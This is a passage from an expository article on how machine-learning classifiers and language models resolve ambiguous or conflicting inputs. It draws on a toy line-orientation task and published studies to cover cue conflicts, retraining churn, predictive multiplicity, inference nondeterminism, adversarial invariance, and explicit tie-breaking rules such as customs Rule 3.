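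The two cues also differ in strength, because the texture usually fills the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's share of texture answers rose linearly as the background changed gradually from white to the full texture. The result of a cue conflict thus depends partly on how much of each cue the experimenter puts into the picture.

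In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add that the supposed textures contained colours and pieces of outline, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged their choices towards shape. They removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs instead of combining conflicting cues in one image. Cutting an image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys its overall shape, while a 6-by-6 grid also destroys local shape. A smoothing filter removes most of the texture. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

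| | Without overall shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

By this measure, the older network depended mainly on local shape, and better training removed much of that dependence. The pattern also varied with subject matter. Networks trained on medical images lost the most performance when colour was removed, and networks trained on satellite and aerial images were the most sensitive to texture. These tests have their own weaknesses. No filter removes a cue completely, shuffling creates artificial edges, and the comparison with people mostly used photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

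Removing a cue also tests something different from setting it against another cue. If the brightness difference is removed from the training images, f in the rule 300f + q is zero for all ten, but q remains ±20, so the rule still classifies them all correctly. This test would not reveal that brightness decides the conflict in image A, where the rule gives 300 × (−0.1) + 20 = −10. A network can likewise classify ordinary photographs correctly with the texture removed and still follow texture when it disagrees with shape.

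Kim and colleagues built a new test with clean, recognisable images of each cue, and ResNet-50's texture preference fell from 0.77 to an almost even 0.49. That test also shows cues in pure form, and it draws its shapes and textures from different categories, such as clocks and strawberries. The later studies are good evidence against the claim that convolutional networks are texture-biased by nature. They do not overturn the observation that these networks usually followed the texture in the original mixed images, and they do not show what the networks would do with a more balanced mixture.

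### Cue conflicts in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, so anyone can use one as a classifier without training it for the task. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) suggests that such models tend to rely on shape by default, though the wording of the question can shift their answers somewhat.

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, extended the method to seven kinds of conflict. They placed two photographs side by side, one above the other, or partly overlapping, and they printed the name of one object across a picture of another. Other images combined the coarse detail of one photograph with the fine detail of a second, or put three photographs into the red, green and blue channels of one picture. Every category appeared equally often in every role,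 so a bias toward cats, for example, could not be mistaken for a bias toward the left side. The models answered a neutral question by choosing one of 16 categories, and the team collected ten human answers for every image.

| Share of answers that followed | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the left photograph, not the right | 51.2% | 72.2% | 47.2% | 53.3% |
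| the top photograph, not the bottom | 50.5% | 69.1% | 34.8% | 62.3% |
| the object, not the printed word | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |
| coarse detail, not fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |

The models show clear tendencies to favour the left or right photograph, or the top or bottom one, although nothing in the question favours either. These tendencies differ from one model to the next. The smallest Qwen3.5 model followed the object over the printed word in 29.4% of cases and the largest in 96.5%, and the InternVL3.5 models changed with size in the same way. Most of the other tendencies changed little with size.

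A model's scores rarely show that a second answer was available. Gavrikov and colleagues measure this with "cue fairness", which is 1 if a model divides its probability evenly among the conflicting cues and 0 if it puts everything on one. With two cues, the measure equals twice the smaller share. For objects with printed words, Gemma-4-12B averaged 0.04, a split of 98 to 2, and InternVL3.5-8B averaged 0.33, roughly 83 to 17. A user who took a high score to mean that the input was clear would be wrong about most of these images.

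When a model follows one of two cues, it may have registered both, or it may never have extracted the other. To tell which, the team fitted linear readouts to the models' internal activity. The readouts recovered the category of each photograph in a side-by-side pair with 96% to 99% accuracy, so Gemma-4-12B tends to choose the left photograph even though it registers the right one. For the three colour channels, accuracy never exceeded 49%, so the models' preference for the green channel may reflect which photograph was easiest to make out. Consistent with this, rewording the question changed some of the choices almost completely and others hardly at all.

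The design forces a single answer, so it cannot show whether a model would name both objects if allowed to. It also cannot show what causes these habits, because the experiment compares finished models without varying their training.

### Learning rules and learning examples

Models also differ in how they extend what they have learned to new combinations of cues. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) borrows a distinction from psychology. A rule-based learner looks for the fewest properties that explain the labels and ignores the rest. An exemplar-based learner compares a new input with remembered examples and uses every property they share.

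To tell rule-based learners from exemplar-based ones, Dasgupta and colleagues use objects with made-up names. Suppose a green diamond is a "dax", a purple circle is a "fep", and the new object is a green circle. This is a cue conflict, and either kind of learner could give either answer. Now add a purple diamond, also a "fep". Since diamonds can have either name, shape can't determine the name, so a rule-based learner goes by colour and calls the green circle a "dax". An exemplar-based learner remains undecided, because the purple diamond shares neither colour nor shape with the green circle.

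The same test works for the line task. Adding horizontal lines on the bright background to the training data would rule out brightness as an explanation. A rule-based learner would then call image A vertical. An exemplar-based learner that gave equal weight to orientation and brightness would still have no basis for choosing a label, because the new bright horizontal images share neither property with image A, which is dark and vertical.

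The experiment compares two training conditions that use the same test inputs. In the "zero-shot" condition, the training data contain only diamonds, so the circle is new. In the "partial exposure" condition, the learner has also seen circles, all of them purple. A rule based on colour gives the right answer in both, so a drop in accuracy from the first to the second indicates exemplar-based learning.

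Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant property. When the training reviews never contained the word, the network classified 84% of the test reviews correctly. When the word appeared only in training reviews of the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell to 30.1%. In a full cue conflict, where the word and the sentiment predicted the label equally well in training, accuracy was 19.7%, so the network classified by the word about four times out of five.

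The effect also appears in photographs of faces. A network had to recognise blond men as men although its training data contained none. It succeeded 60.2% of the time when the data included blond women and 75.1% of the time when the researchers removed them. Including the blond women hurt accuracy because they taught the network to associate blond hair with the label "woman". Network size made no clear difference in these experiments.

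To check whether the networks were merely picking up the correlation between the irrelevant property and the label, Dasgupta and colleagues built other training sets. These kept exactly the same correlation but had examples of every combination, including a few of the kind they tested. The drop nearly disappeared. So a model's behavior depends on which combinations it was trained on, as well as on how strongly the two properties are correlated. But the researchers say they cannot identify what makes a type of model rule-based or exemplar-based, and their networks were far smaller than current ones.

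An exemplar-based answer also depends on how similarity is measured. The simplest such method finds the training image with the smallest sum of squared pixel differences and copies its label. Image A differs by 0.04 in each of 25 pixels from the vertical training image with the same line, so the squared differences sum to 0.04. The sum is 8 for any horizontal training image, because eight pixels differ by 1. The method therefore labels image A vertical without using any concept of orientation. For the zigzag, the sum is 9.85 for the nearest vertical image and 10.17 for the nearest horizontal one, so the method labels it vertical too, but only because of the small difference in brightness.

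### Inputs on which no cue applies

Neither of these ways of learning gives a sensible reason for labelling image D, which has no line. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's scores often drift towards a constant close to the best answer it could give without seeing the input. They define that best answer as the constant output that minimises the average loss over the training labels. For an ordinary classifier, this is the frequency of each label. If 90% of the training images were horizontal, a very unfamiliar image would tend to get a score of 90% for "horizontal". With five training images of each kind, the scores would tend towards a tie.

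The team tested this on eight datasets of images and text. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches in place of photographs and pictures with artificial noise. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a simple model to distinguish those inputs from the training data. The better this model distinguished them, the closer the network's scores came to the constant.

Kang and colleagues also propose a mechanism. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. The weights respond most strongly to patterns that were common in training, so an unfamiliar input produces a weaker signal that shrinks further with each layer. The added constants then determine most of the output, and in trained networks they reproduce the label frequencies. The researchers measured each step in networks trained on small images and analysed a simplified kind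 of network mathematically.

Image D illustrates both parts of the explanation. Its pixels add up to zero, so the brightness rule outputs only its constant, −1. This is a poor default because the midpoint between the two kinds of training image is 0. The orientation rule has no constant term and outputs only 0.1 for image D, so it behaves much as Kang and colleagues would expect of a trained network.

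Their results are averages over many inputs, and they found exceptions, including adversarial inputs. Most of the unfamiliar inputs also had a correct label, since a sketch of a dog still shows a dog, so the tests provide little evidence about images that no label fits. Even if the scores are nearly equal, one label still scores highest, and whatever signal remains in the image determines which.

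There are many exceptions. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one category. They started from random noise and changed its pixels step by step to raise the score for, say, "cat", until the score passed 90%. After collecting many such images, they estimated how many independent directions the set varies in. Their main measure is (Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j², where λ_j is the variance along direction j. This equals the number of directions when all the variances are the same.

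In a standard network trained on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 values each, the set of images assigned to a category had about 3,060 dimensions. Real photographs of a category vary along only about 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the measure. The images the search found look like noise to people. For larger images, with 150,528 values each, the set had more than 130,000 dimensions. Results for CLIP were similar, whether the text to match was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters.

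In the line task, one can count the images that the brightness rule scores higher than any real vertical line, instead of searching for them. There are 33,554,432 ways to fill a 5×5 grid with pure black and white. Every image with at least six white pixels outscores all real vertical lines, and 99.8% of the images have that many.

This seems to contradict the finding that networks become cautious on unfamiliar inputs because the two studies sampled different inputs. Kang and colleagues mostly used inputs that were not chosen to mislead the network, while Salvatore and colleagues searched for high scores, much as an attacker would. Their search shows that confidently labelled images lie close to almost any starting point, but not what share of all images they make up, since a set of images can come close to almost every other image and still be a tiny share of the total. Each search also starts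 from different noise and may move only a short way, so some of the measured variety comes from the starting points. The comparison with people is limited too, because it counts only natural photographs, and people also recognise cats in cartoons and line drawings.

The study compared 18 networks, most of them trained to resist adversarial changes. The harder a network was to fool, the fewer dimensions its confident images filled. For the most resistant networks, these images still filled around 250 dimensions on average, and most were unrecognisable. Some images began to look like a horse, a dog or a deer, but only in the categories with the fewest dimensions.

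## What consistency means and how it is measured

A classifier that resolves an ambiguous input by accident may still resolve it the same way every time. Whether that makes it consistent depends on what you compare, because people use "consistent" for at least five different properties.

One more rule for the line task shows how two of these properties can come apart. It scans the image row by row from the top left until it finds a pixel above 0.5, then looks at that pixel's neighbours. If the pixel below is also above 0.5, the rule returns "vertical", and if the pixel to the right is, it returns "horizontal". This first-step rule sorts all ten training images correctly. It also labels the zigzag in image B "horizontal" every time, because that zigzag starts with a step to the right. Turning the image by 180 degrees produces a zigzag that starts with a step down:

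```
1 0 0 0 0
1 1 0 0 0
0 1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1 0
0 0 0 1 1
```

A half-turn keeps vertical lines vertical and horizontal lines horizontal, so it should not affect the label. However, the first-step rule labels the turned zigzag "vertical". The rule is repeatable, but it gives two equivalent images different labels.

| Property | What one compares | A case that has it but lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | two runs of one model on the same input | The first-step rule always gives each zigzag the same label, but a half-turn changes the label. |
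| Robustness to irrelevant changes | an input and a copy with a change that should not matter | A classifier that returns "vertical" for everything never changes its answer, but it gets every horizontal line wrong. |
| Stability across versions | a model before and after retraining or an update | Every version of one company's model goes by brightness and every version of another's by orientation, so the two companies' models disagree on image A. |
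| Agreement between models | different models on the same input | Two models that both go by brightness label image A "horizontal", although the labels are supposed to mean orientation. |
| Agreement with a standard | a model's output and the output the standard requires | If the standard accepts either label for a zigzag, a model that picks one at random meets the standard but is not repeatable. |

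If a standard assigns exactly one label to each input, a model that always follows it is also repeatable, and any two such models agree. However, repeatability and agreement do not show that models follow the standard, because a model can make the same mistake on every run and after an update, and other models can make it too.

### Changes that should not matter

The usual measure of robustness is the flip rate, the share of inputs whose label changes when a tester makes a change that should not matter. If the tester darkens every pixel by 0.03, the brightness rule relabels all five vertical training images as "horizontal" and leaves the horizontal ones unchanged, giving a flip rate of 50%. If the tester can choose whether to lighten or darken each image, all ten can be flipped. The orientation rule has a flip rate of zero in both tests, because shifting every pixel by the same amount changes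 the squared column totals and the squared row totals equally.

Research on adversarial perturbations mostly uses a worst-case measure called robust error. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define it as

L_ε(f) = E[ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ]

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label of input x, and Δ is a change no larger than ε. The expression in braces is 1 when true and 0 when false, so an input counts as an error if any permitted change leads to a wrong label. Because the formula needs a correct label, it cannot be used for an input like the zigzag, although the flip rate can.

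Both measures depend on which inputs and changes the tester includes. For example, the first-step rule has a flip rate of zero under half-turns on the ten training images, and its inconsistency shows up only when the test set includes a zigzag.

### Retraining and updates

Churn is the share of inputs whose label changes between two versions of a model. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measure it for models that differ in their sample of training data. For one input x,

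ρ(x) = P(model A's label for x ≠ model B's label for x)

where A and B learn from independently drawn training sets. Researchers rarely have two such sets, so they simulate them by bootstrapping. They draw examples from the one set they have, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Some examples then appear several times and others not at all. Prastalo and Jablonka trained ten models this way for each task and averaged the disagreement over all 45 pairs of models and all test inputs.

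In nine tasks about molecules and materials, the accuracy of two retrained models differed by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but their labels differed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test inputs. Most of these differences don't affect overall accuracy because newly correct answers offset new errors. In a task with 242 test molecules, about 39 received a different label after retraining, but the number of correct answers changed by only about four.

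Averaging several models, each trained on its own bootstrap sample, cut churn by 40% to 54%. Averaging models trained on the same data from different random starting weights had no reliable effect. Prastalo and Jablonka also trained two networks together with a penalty for disagreeing, which cut churn by a median of 45% across tasks compared with averaging two networks. These methods make the answer easier to reproduce, but not necessarily correct. If half of the models follow brightness on image A and half follow orientation, their average is close to a tie. If most follow brightness, the average will reliably return the wrong orientation.

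Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, look at the same disagreement one input at a time. They train B models on bootstrap samples and count how many give the input label 0 (B₀) and label 1 (B₁). Self-consistency is the share of pairs of models that agree:

SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

With 101 models, self-consistency is 1 if they all give the same label and 0.495 if they split 51 to 50. Churn is one minus the average self-consistency. The average can conceal large differences between cases, as Cooper and colleagues showed with COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. For about half of the people in the test set, self-consistency was below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 models gave the minority label. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so the label depended almost entirely on which model one used.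 Self-consistency is calculated without the true outcome, so a learning process can be perfectly self-consistent and wrong, as Cooper and colleagues point out.

When a company replaces a model with a better one, users mainly notice the answers that got worse. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports this rate for small open language models released between late 2023 and April 2025. The table shows results for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

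| Update | Accuracy change, MMLU-Pro | Correct answers lost | Accuracy change, GSM8K | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 points | 29.3% | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

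On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 questions correctly. Qwen3 got 365 of those wrong but correctly answered about 430 that Qwen2.5 had missed. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since the old models answered at most 42% of the questions correctly and had to reply without working through the problem. The MMLU-Pro figures are therefore weak evidence of how much a much stronger model would change. They do show that a new model can be 14 points more accurate than the old one and still lose a quarter of the answers the old one got right.

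### Equally accurate models

Suppose two models are each 95% accurate on 1,000 test inputs, so each makes 50 mistakes. Wherever they disagree, at least one is wrong, so they can disagree on at most 50 + 50 = 100 inputs, or 10%. They reach that limit if they never make a mistake on the same input. If there are only two labels and both models are wrong on the same 20 inputs, they disagree on 30 + 30 = 60 inputs.

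Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove the general version. If a baseline model h₀ has error rate R, and another model's error rate is higher by at most ε, the two disagree on at most 2R + ε of the inputs. A 95% accurate model and a 94% accurate one can thus disagree on up to 11%. "Predictive multiplicity" is their name for the situation in which competing models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting labels. They measure it in two ways, where S is the set of all models of a given type whose error is within ε of the baseline's:

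discrepancy = max over h in S of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that switching to a single competing model could change. Ambiguity is the share of inputs that at least one competing model would label differently. Ambiguity in this sense is a property of the set of models, and it does not show whether the labels' definitions settle which label an input should get.

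Marx and colleagues give a small example with 100 inputs in four groups of 25. No linear classifier can label all four groups correctly, and the four best classifiers each mislabel a different group. Any two of them disagree on 50 inputs, so discrepancy is 50%, which is the upper limit of twice the 25% error rate. On every input, one of the four disagrees with the other three, so ambiguity is 100%.

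On COMPAS, with a tolerance of one percentage point, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity 44%. Across eight datasets on rearrest and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. Marx and colleagues found these values by searching systematically through all linear classifiers. When they instead compared 1,100 models trained with different settings, they found a discrepancy of only 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. Retraining a model a few times can therefore reveal multiplicity but cannot rule it out.

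Modern networks are too large for an exhaustive search, so later studies rely on retraining. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) combined five sets of medical images with four network designs and trained 50 models for each combination, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. In all but one combination, the differences in accuracy between models were not statistically significant. This is partly because test data was limited, as measured accuracy on one breast ultrasound task varied by up to 16 points. The share of images on which the 50 models were not unanimous ranged from 1.2% for a blood cell task to 50% for a breast ultrasound task.

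Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two independently trained models typically disagree about as often as a single model errs, provided their scores match how often they are right. Two 95% accurate models would therefore disagree on about 5% of inputs, half the possible maximum. In Prastalo and Jablonka's tasks, the models disagreed less, at roughly half to three quarters of the error rate. Agreement tends to rise with accuracy. A larger network raised accuracy on the ultrasound images by 4.4 percentage points and the share of images the models classified unanimously by 12.8 points. On tasks where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement barely changed.

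In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) try to remove disagreement among good models. They correct training examples whose labels none of the good models can predict, adjust models that are biased near an input, and reconcile pairs of models that conflict there. In their experiments, these steps reduced disagreement and kept accuracy competitive.

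These links between accuracy and agreement hold only for inputs like those in the test set. The brightness rule and the orientation rule are both 100% accurate on the ten training images, so they must agree on all ten, but they disagree on all four of the new images. Accuracy on a test set that leaves out ambiguous inputs puts no limit on how often two models will disagree on such inputs.

### Where disagreement gathers

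Models disagree more on some inputs than on others. Lockfisch and colleagues found that disagreement was concentrated on particular images, while the models were unanimous on most others. Prastalo and Jablonka retrained a model once and ranked the test inputs by how much the two versions differed. Reviewing the top 30% caught between 58% and 100% of the labels that changed in other retrainings. This ranking worked better than one based on a single model's own uncertainty.

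For language models, the link between low confidence and lost answers depends on the task. Sheng and Lu compared answers that an update lost with answers that it kept. On MMLU-Pro, the old model had been less confident in a randomly chosen lost answer than in a randomly chosen kept one 74% to 84% of the time. On GSM8K the figure was 54% to 68%, and on a set of programming tasks it was around 50%, the level expected by chance, though each update lost only 10 to 17 answers there. For image classifiers, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) gives a plausible reason for such a link. When the two highest scores are close, a slight shift of the decision boundary is enough to change the label.

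None of these studies compared disagreement among models with disagreement among people, so they don't show that models differ on the inputs people find ambiguous. The two kinds of disagreement are probably only loosely connected. Most of the digits on which Weiss and colleagues' classifier was least certain were not ambiguous, and the agents in the maze study split because of how computers store colour. Models can also agree on an ambiguous input if they all learned the same cue. In some of the medical imaging cases, all 50 models gave the same wrong diagnosis, so comparing them would not have exposed the error.

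### How rounding settles a near tie

Language models often give different answers to the same question, although a deterministic program should at least be repeatable. The models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and score every possible next token. Users can set the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

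The scores themselves can vary with the order of addition, because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits after each addition and applies the brightness rule to image C, the vertical line over shading, whose pixels add up to exactly 5. If it adds the columns from left to right, the total is −0.3 after the two dark columns and 4.7 after the line. Each pixel in the bright columns then adds 0.02 or 0.04, which rounding removes, so the total stays at 4.7 and the label is "horizontal". If it adds them from right to left, the total is 0.3 after the bright columns and 5.3 after the line. Rounding then removes the dark pixels' values, and the label is "vertical". Real computers keep more digits, so rounding can change the label only in much closer ties.

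Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies changing batch sizes as the main cause of variation in language models' outputs. Many engineers had blamed processors that finish parallel work in an unpredictable order. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up long sums, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Repeating an identical batch gives identical results, but users cannot control how many other people are sending requests, so the same request can be rounded differently each time.

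To measure the effect, the team asked a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, with 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, and rounding determined which one the model gave.

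Once two texts differ, every later token depends on different preceding words, and further near ties can make the texts diverge more. Two of the answers, picked at random, would agree at that token about 98% of the time but match in full less than 8% of the time. A classifier that returns a single label is much less exposed to this problem than a chatbot that writes a page. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) tests repeatability with multiple-choice questions, whose one-letter answers are easy to compare.

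*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary across processors and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The standard conversion from scores to probabilities predicts this pattern. If two tokens share all the probability and their scores differ by d, the higher-scoring one gets p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A small error η in d changes p by about ηp(1 − p), which is 0.25η when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01η when p is 0.99.

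Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and an improved version took 42. This change ensures only repeatability. The model now always gives the same birthplace when asked the same question, but rewording the question could still change the answer.

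Evidence on how much this affects accuracy is less direct. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), Atil and colleagues found that accuracy on the same questions could shift by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes a more systematic test, running the same questions under 12 hardware and software configurations at three levels of numerical precision and comparing how much accuracy varies at each level.

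### When a constant answer is the mistake

A classifier can also be too constant. If a horizontal line replaces the vertical one in a training image and the background stays bright, the label should change, but the pixels still add up to 5.5, so the brightness rule still returns "vertical". The same rule changes its label when every pixel darkens by a barely visible 0.03, which should not affect the label.

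*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studied such failures in digit classifiers. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that its correct label changes but the classifier's label does not. The paper's extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same label. It looks perfectly robust because no perturbation can change its output, but it is wrong when a perturbation turns the digit into a different one.

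To make these examples, the team started from a test digit, say an 8, and looked for the most similar training image of another digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then altered the 8 to resemble that image. One method changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 of the 784 on average. The other could change every pixel, but by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. For 98 of the 100 originals, everyone gave the same label.

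Jacobsen and colleagues report that people changed their label for 55% of the digits with few altered pixels and 21% of the others. The figures drop to 48% and 14% if we count only digits for which at least 70% of raters agreed on a new label. Many of the altered images were probably ambiguous, since no label reached 70% agreement for 18 of the 100 digits with few altered pixels.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues, largely the same team, allowed larger changes and added digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the automatic method changed the human label for 37% of the digits and the manual method for 88%. They then tested six classifiers on the digits whose human label had changed. When only a few pixels had been altered, an ordinary network gave the new label for 80% of the digits, while five models designed to resist small perturbations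 did so for 27% to 58%. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the ordinary network did so for 51% and the others for 8% to 27%.

The comparison with the ordinary network is not entirely reliable, because in the 2019 paper that network scored only 54% on the digits with few altered pixels, slightly below two of the resistant models. Tramèr and colleagues got better evidence from a further experiment, in which they trained a series of networks to resist increasingly large perturbations. The larger the perturbation a network could resist, the less often it agreed with people on the altered digits.

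One published classifier disagreed with people on many altered digits despite a mathematical guarantee. It was proven to keep the correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it relied on the assumption that such changes never alter which digit the image shows.

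The line task shows why no fixed limit on the size of a change works well. Without the brightness difference, moving a vertical line to the next column changes ten pixels and does not affect its label. Turning the line in the middle column into a horizontal one changes only eight. A classifier that ignored every change of up to ten pixels would miss the turn, and one that reacted to every change of eight or more would also react to the move. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

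Training on rotated and shifted digits brought the resistant networks closer to people's labels, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network. Later evidence from colour photographs is more favourable to resistant networks. Salvatore and colleagues found that some images that the most resistant networks label with confidence begin to look like the right animal. But they did not test small changes that turn one object into another, so their study does not show that the trade-off has gone away.

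## Explicit tie-breaking rules

The label that a trained model gives an ambiguous input can depend on a random seed, the batch size or a cue that nobody meant it to use. To avoid this, people can write an explicit tie-breaking rule that specifies in advance which label to return when several fit. Customs officers, doctors and programmers all use such rules, often without machine learning.

For the line task, one could count a pixel as bright if its value is above 0.5 and then apply these instructions:

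- If the image has a fully bright column and no fully bright row, return "vertical".
- If it has a fully bright row and no fully bright column, return "horizontal".
- In every other case, return "horizontal".

This full-line rule sorts all ten training images correctly and labels images A and C vertical. Its last instruction breaks ties by labelling the zigzag and the empty image D "horizontal". Unlike the first-step rule, it gives the zigzag the same label after a half-turn. The rule needed a default, but the choice of "horizontal" was arbitrary because nothing in the images favours it.

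| | Implicit resolution | Explicit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Can one state it before the case arises? | No, one has to run the model on such an input | Yes |
| Which inputs does it cover? | Every input | Inputs that meet the rule's condition |
| Can one check compliance? | No, there is nothing to comply with | Yes, if one can tell whether the condition holds |
| Can one change it without retraining? | Usually not | Yes, if the rule runs outside the model |
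| Do irrelevant properties affect it? | Yes, if the model learned to use them | Only if the rule or its condition depends on them |

An explicit rule leaves some inputs without a label unless it ends with a catch-all like "in every other case". Without one, a rule whose author had thought only of zigzags would not prescribe a label for image D. Implicit resolution covers more inputs, but the model also returns a label where no label makes sense.

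Developers can change the default in the full-line rule by editing one word, and only images without a clear line get a new label. Retraining a model to treat zigzags differently may also change its labels for other inputs. Developers lose this advantage if they teach the model the rule through examples, because changing the rule then requires retraining.

### Equal scores and ambiguous inputs

Programmers often add a tie-breaking rule, such as "if the two scores are equal, return 'horizontal'". With the brightness rule as the classifier, only image C of the four new images ties. It shows an obvious vertical line, so the tie-breaking rule gives it the wrong label. The tie-breaking rule doesn't affect the zigzag or the empty image, because the brightness rule scores both far from a tie.

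Extending the instruction to near ties does not help, because all ten training images score closer to zero than the zigzag does, and any band wide enough to include the zigzag would include them too. The orientation rule is a better basis for a band because it gives the zigzag 0, the empty image 0.1, and every image with a real line about +20 or −20. A band from −1 to +1 therefore includes only the two images without a clear orientation.

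A rule about scores is therefore useful only if the scores reflect the ambiguity, and often they do not. For example, when a picture contained a conflicting printed word, the vision-language model Gemma-4-12B usually favoured one answer so strongly that a rule for near ties would seldom have applied. A rule can instead state its condition in terms of the input, as the full-line rule does, but then a person or another program has to recognise when the condition holds.

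### Priority orders

Customs authorities classify goods by the Harmonized System, a numbered list of headings that the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains. The heading helps determine the duty on a product, so a tie can be worth money. For goods that fit two or more headings, WCO's *Rule 3* prescribes three tests in a fixed order:

1. Choose the heading with the most specific description.
2. If that fails, classify mixtures, composite goods and retail sets by the material or component that gives them their essential character.
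3. If that fails too, choose the heading that comes last in numerical order among those that equally merit consideration.

An electric shaver, for instance, could count as a motorised hand tool or a domestic appliance, but it goes under the heading that names shavers because a name is more specific than a class. A carpet made for cars goes under carpets rather than car accessories for a similar reason.

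The first test can't settle cases where each heading describes only part of a product, because the rule treats such headings as equally specific, even if one gives a more complete description. A boxed spaghetti meal with uncooked pasta (heading 19.02), grated cheese (04.06) and tomato sauce (21.03) therefore goes to the second test, which classifies it as pasta. If officers had gone straight to the third test, the meal would have counted as tomato sauce, because 21.03 is the highest heading number. A hairdressing set with electric clippers, scissors, a brush, a towel and a comb would also have counted as a comb.

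The order thus puts the two tests based on what the product is before the arbitrary third test, which is needed because the first two can fail to produce an answer. The first two give sensible answers but require judgement. The WCO acknowledges that it cannot lay down "hard and fast rules" for which description is more specific. Essential character may depend on bulk, quantity, weight, value or the role of a material in the product's use, and the deciding factor varies between kinds of goods. Even the third test requires some judgement, because an officer can apply it mechanically only after concluding that the remaining headings have equal merit.

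Specific notes in the system override all three tests. For example, under a note to Chapter 97, which covers works of art and antiques, goods that fit both heading 97.06 and one of the headings from 97.01 to 97.05 must go in the earlier heading. The last-in-order test would put them in 97.06.

### Defaults under doubt

Doctors use the TNM system to describe the extent of a cancer. T describes the size and extent of the main tumour, N the nearby lymph nodes, and M metastases (spread to distant parts of the body). Each category is given a number, with higher numbers meaning more advanced disease, and the combination determines the overall stage. The Union for International Cancer Control (UICC) and the American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC) publish closely related versions of the system.

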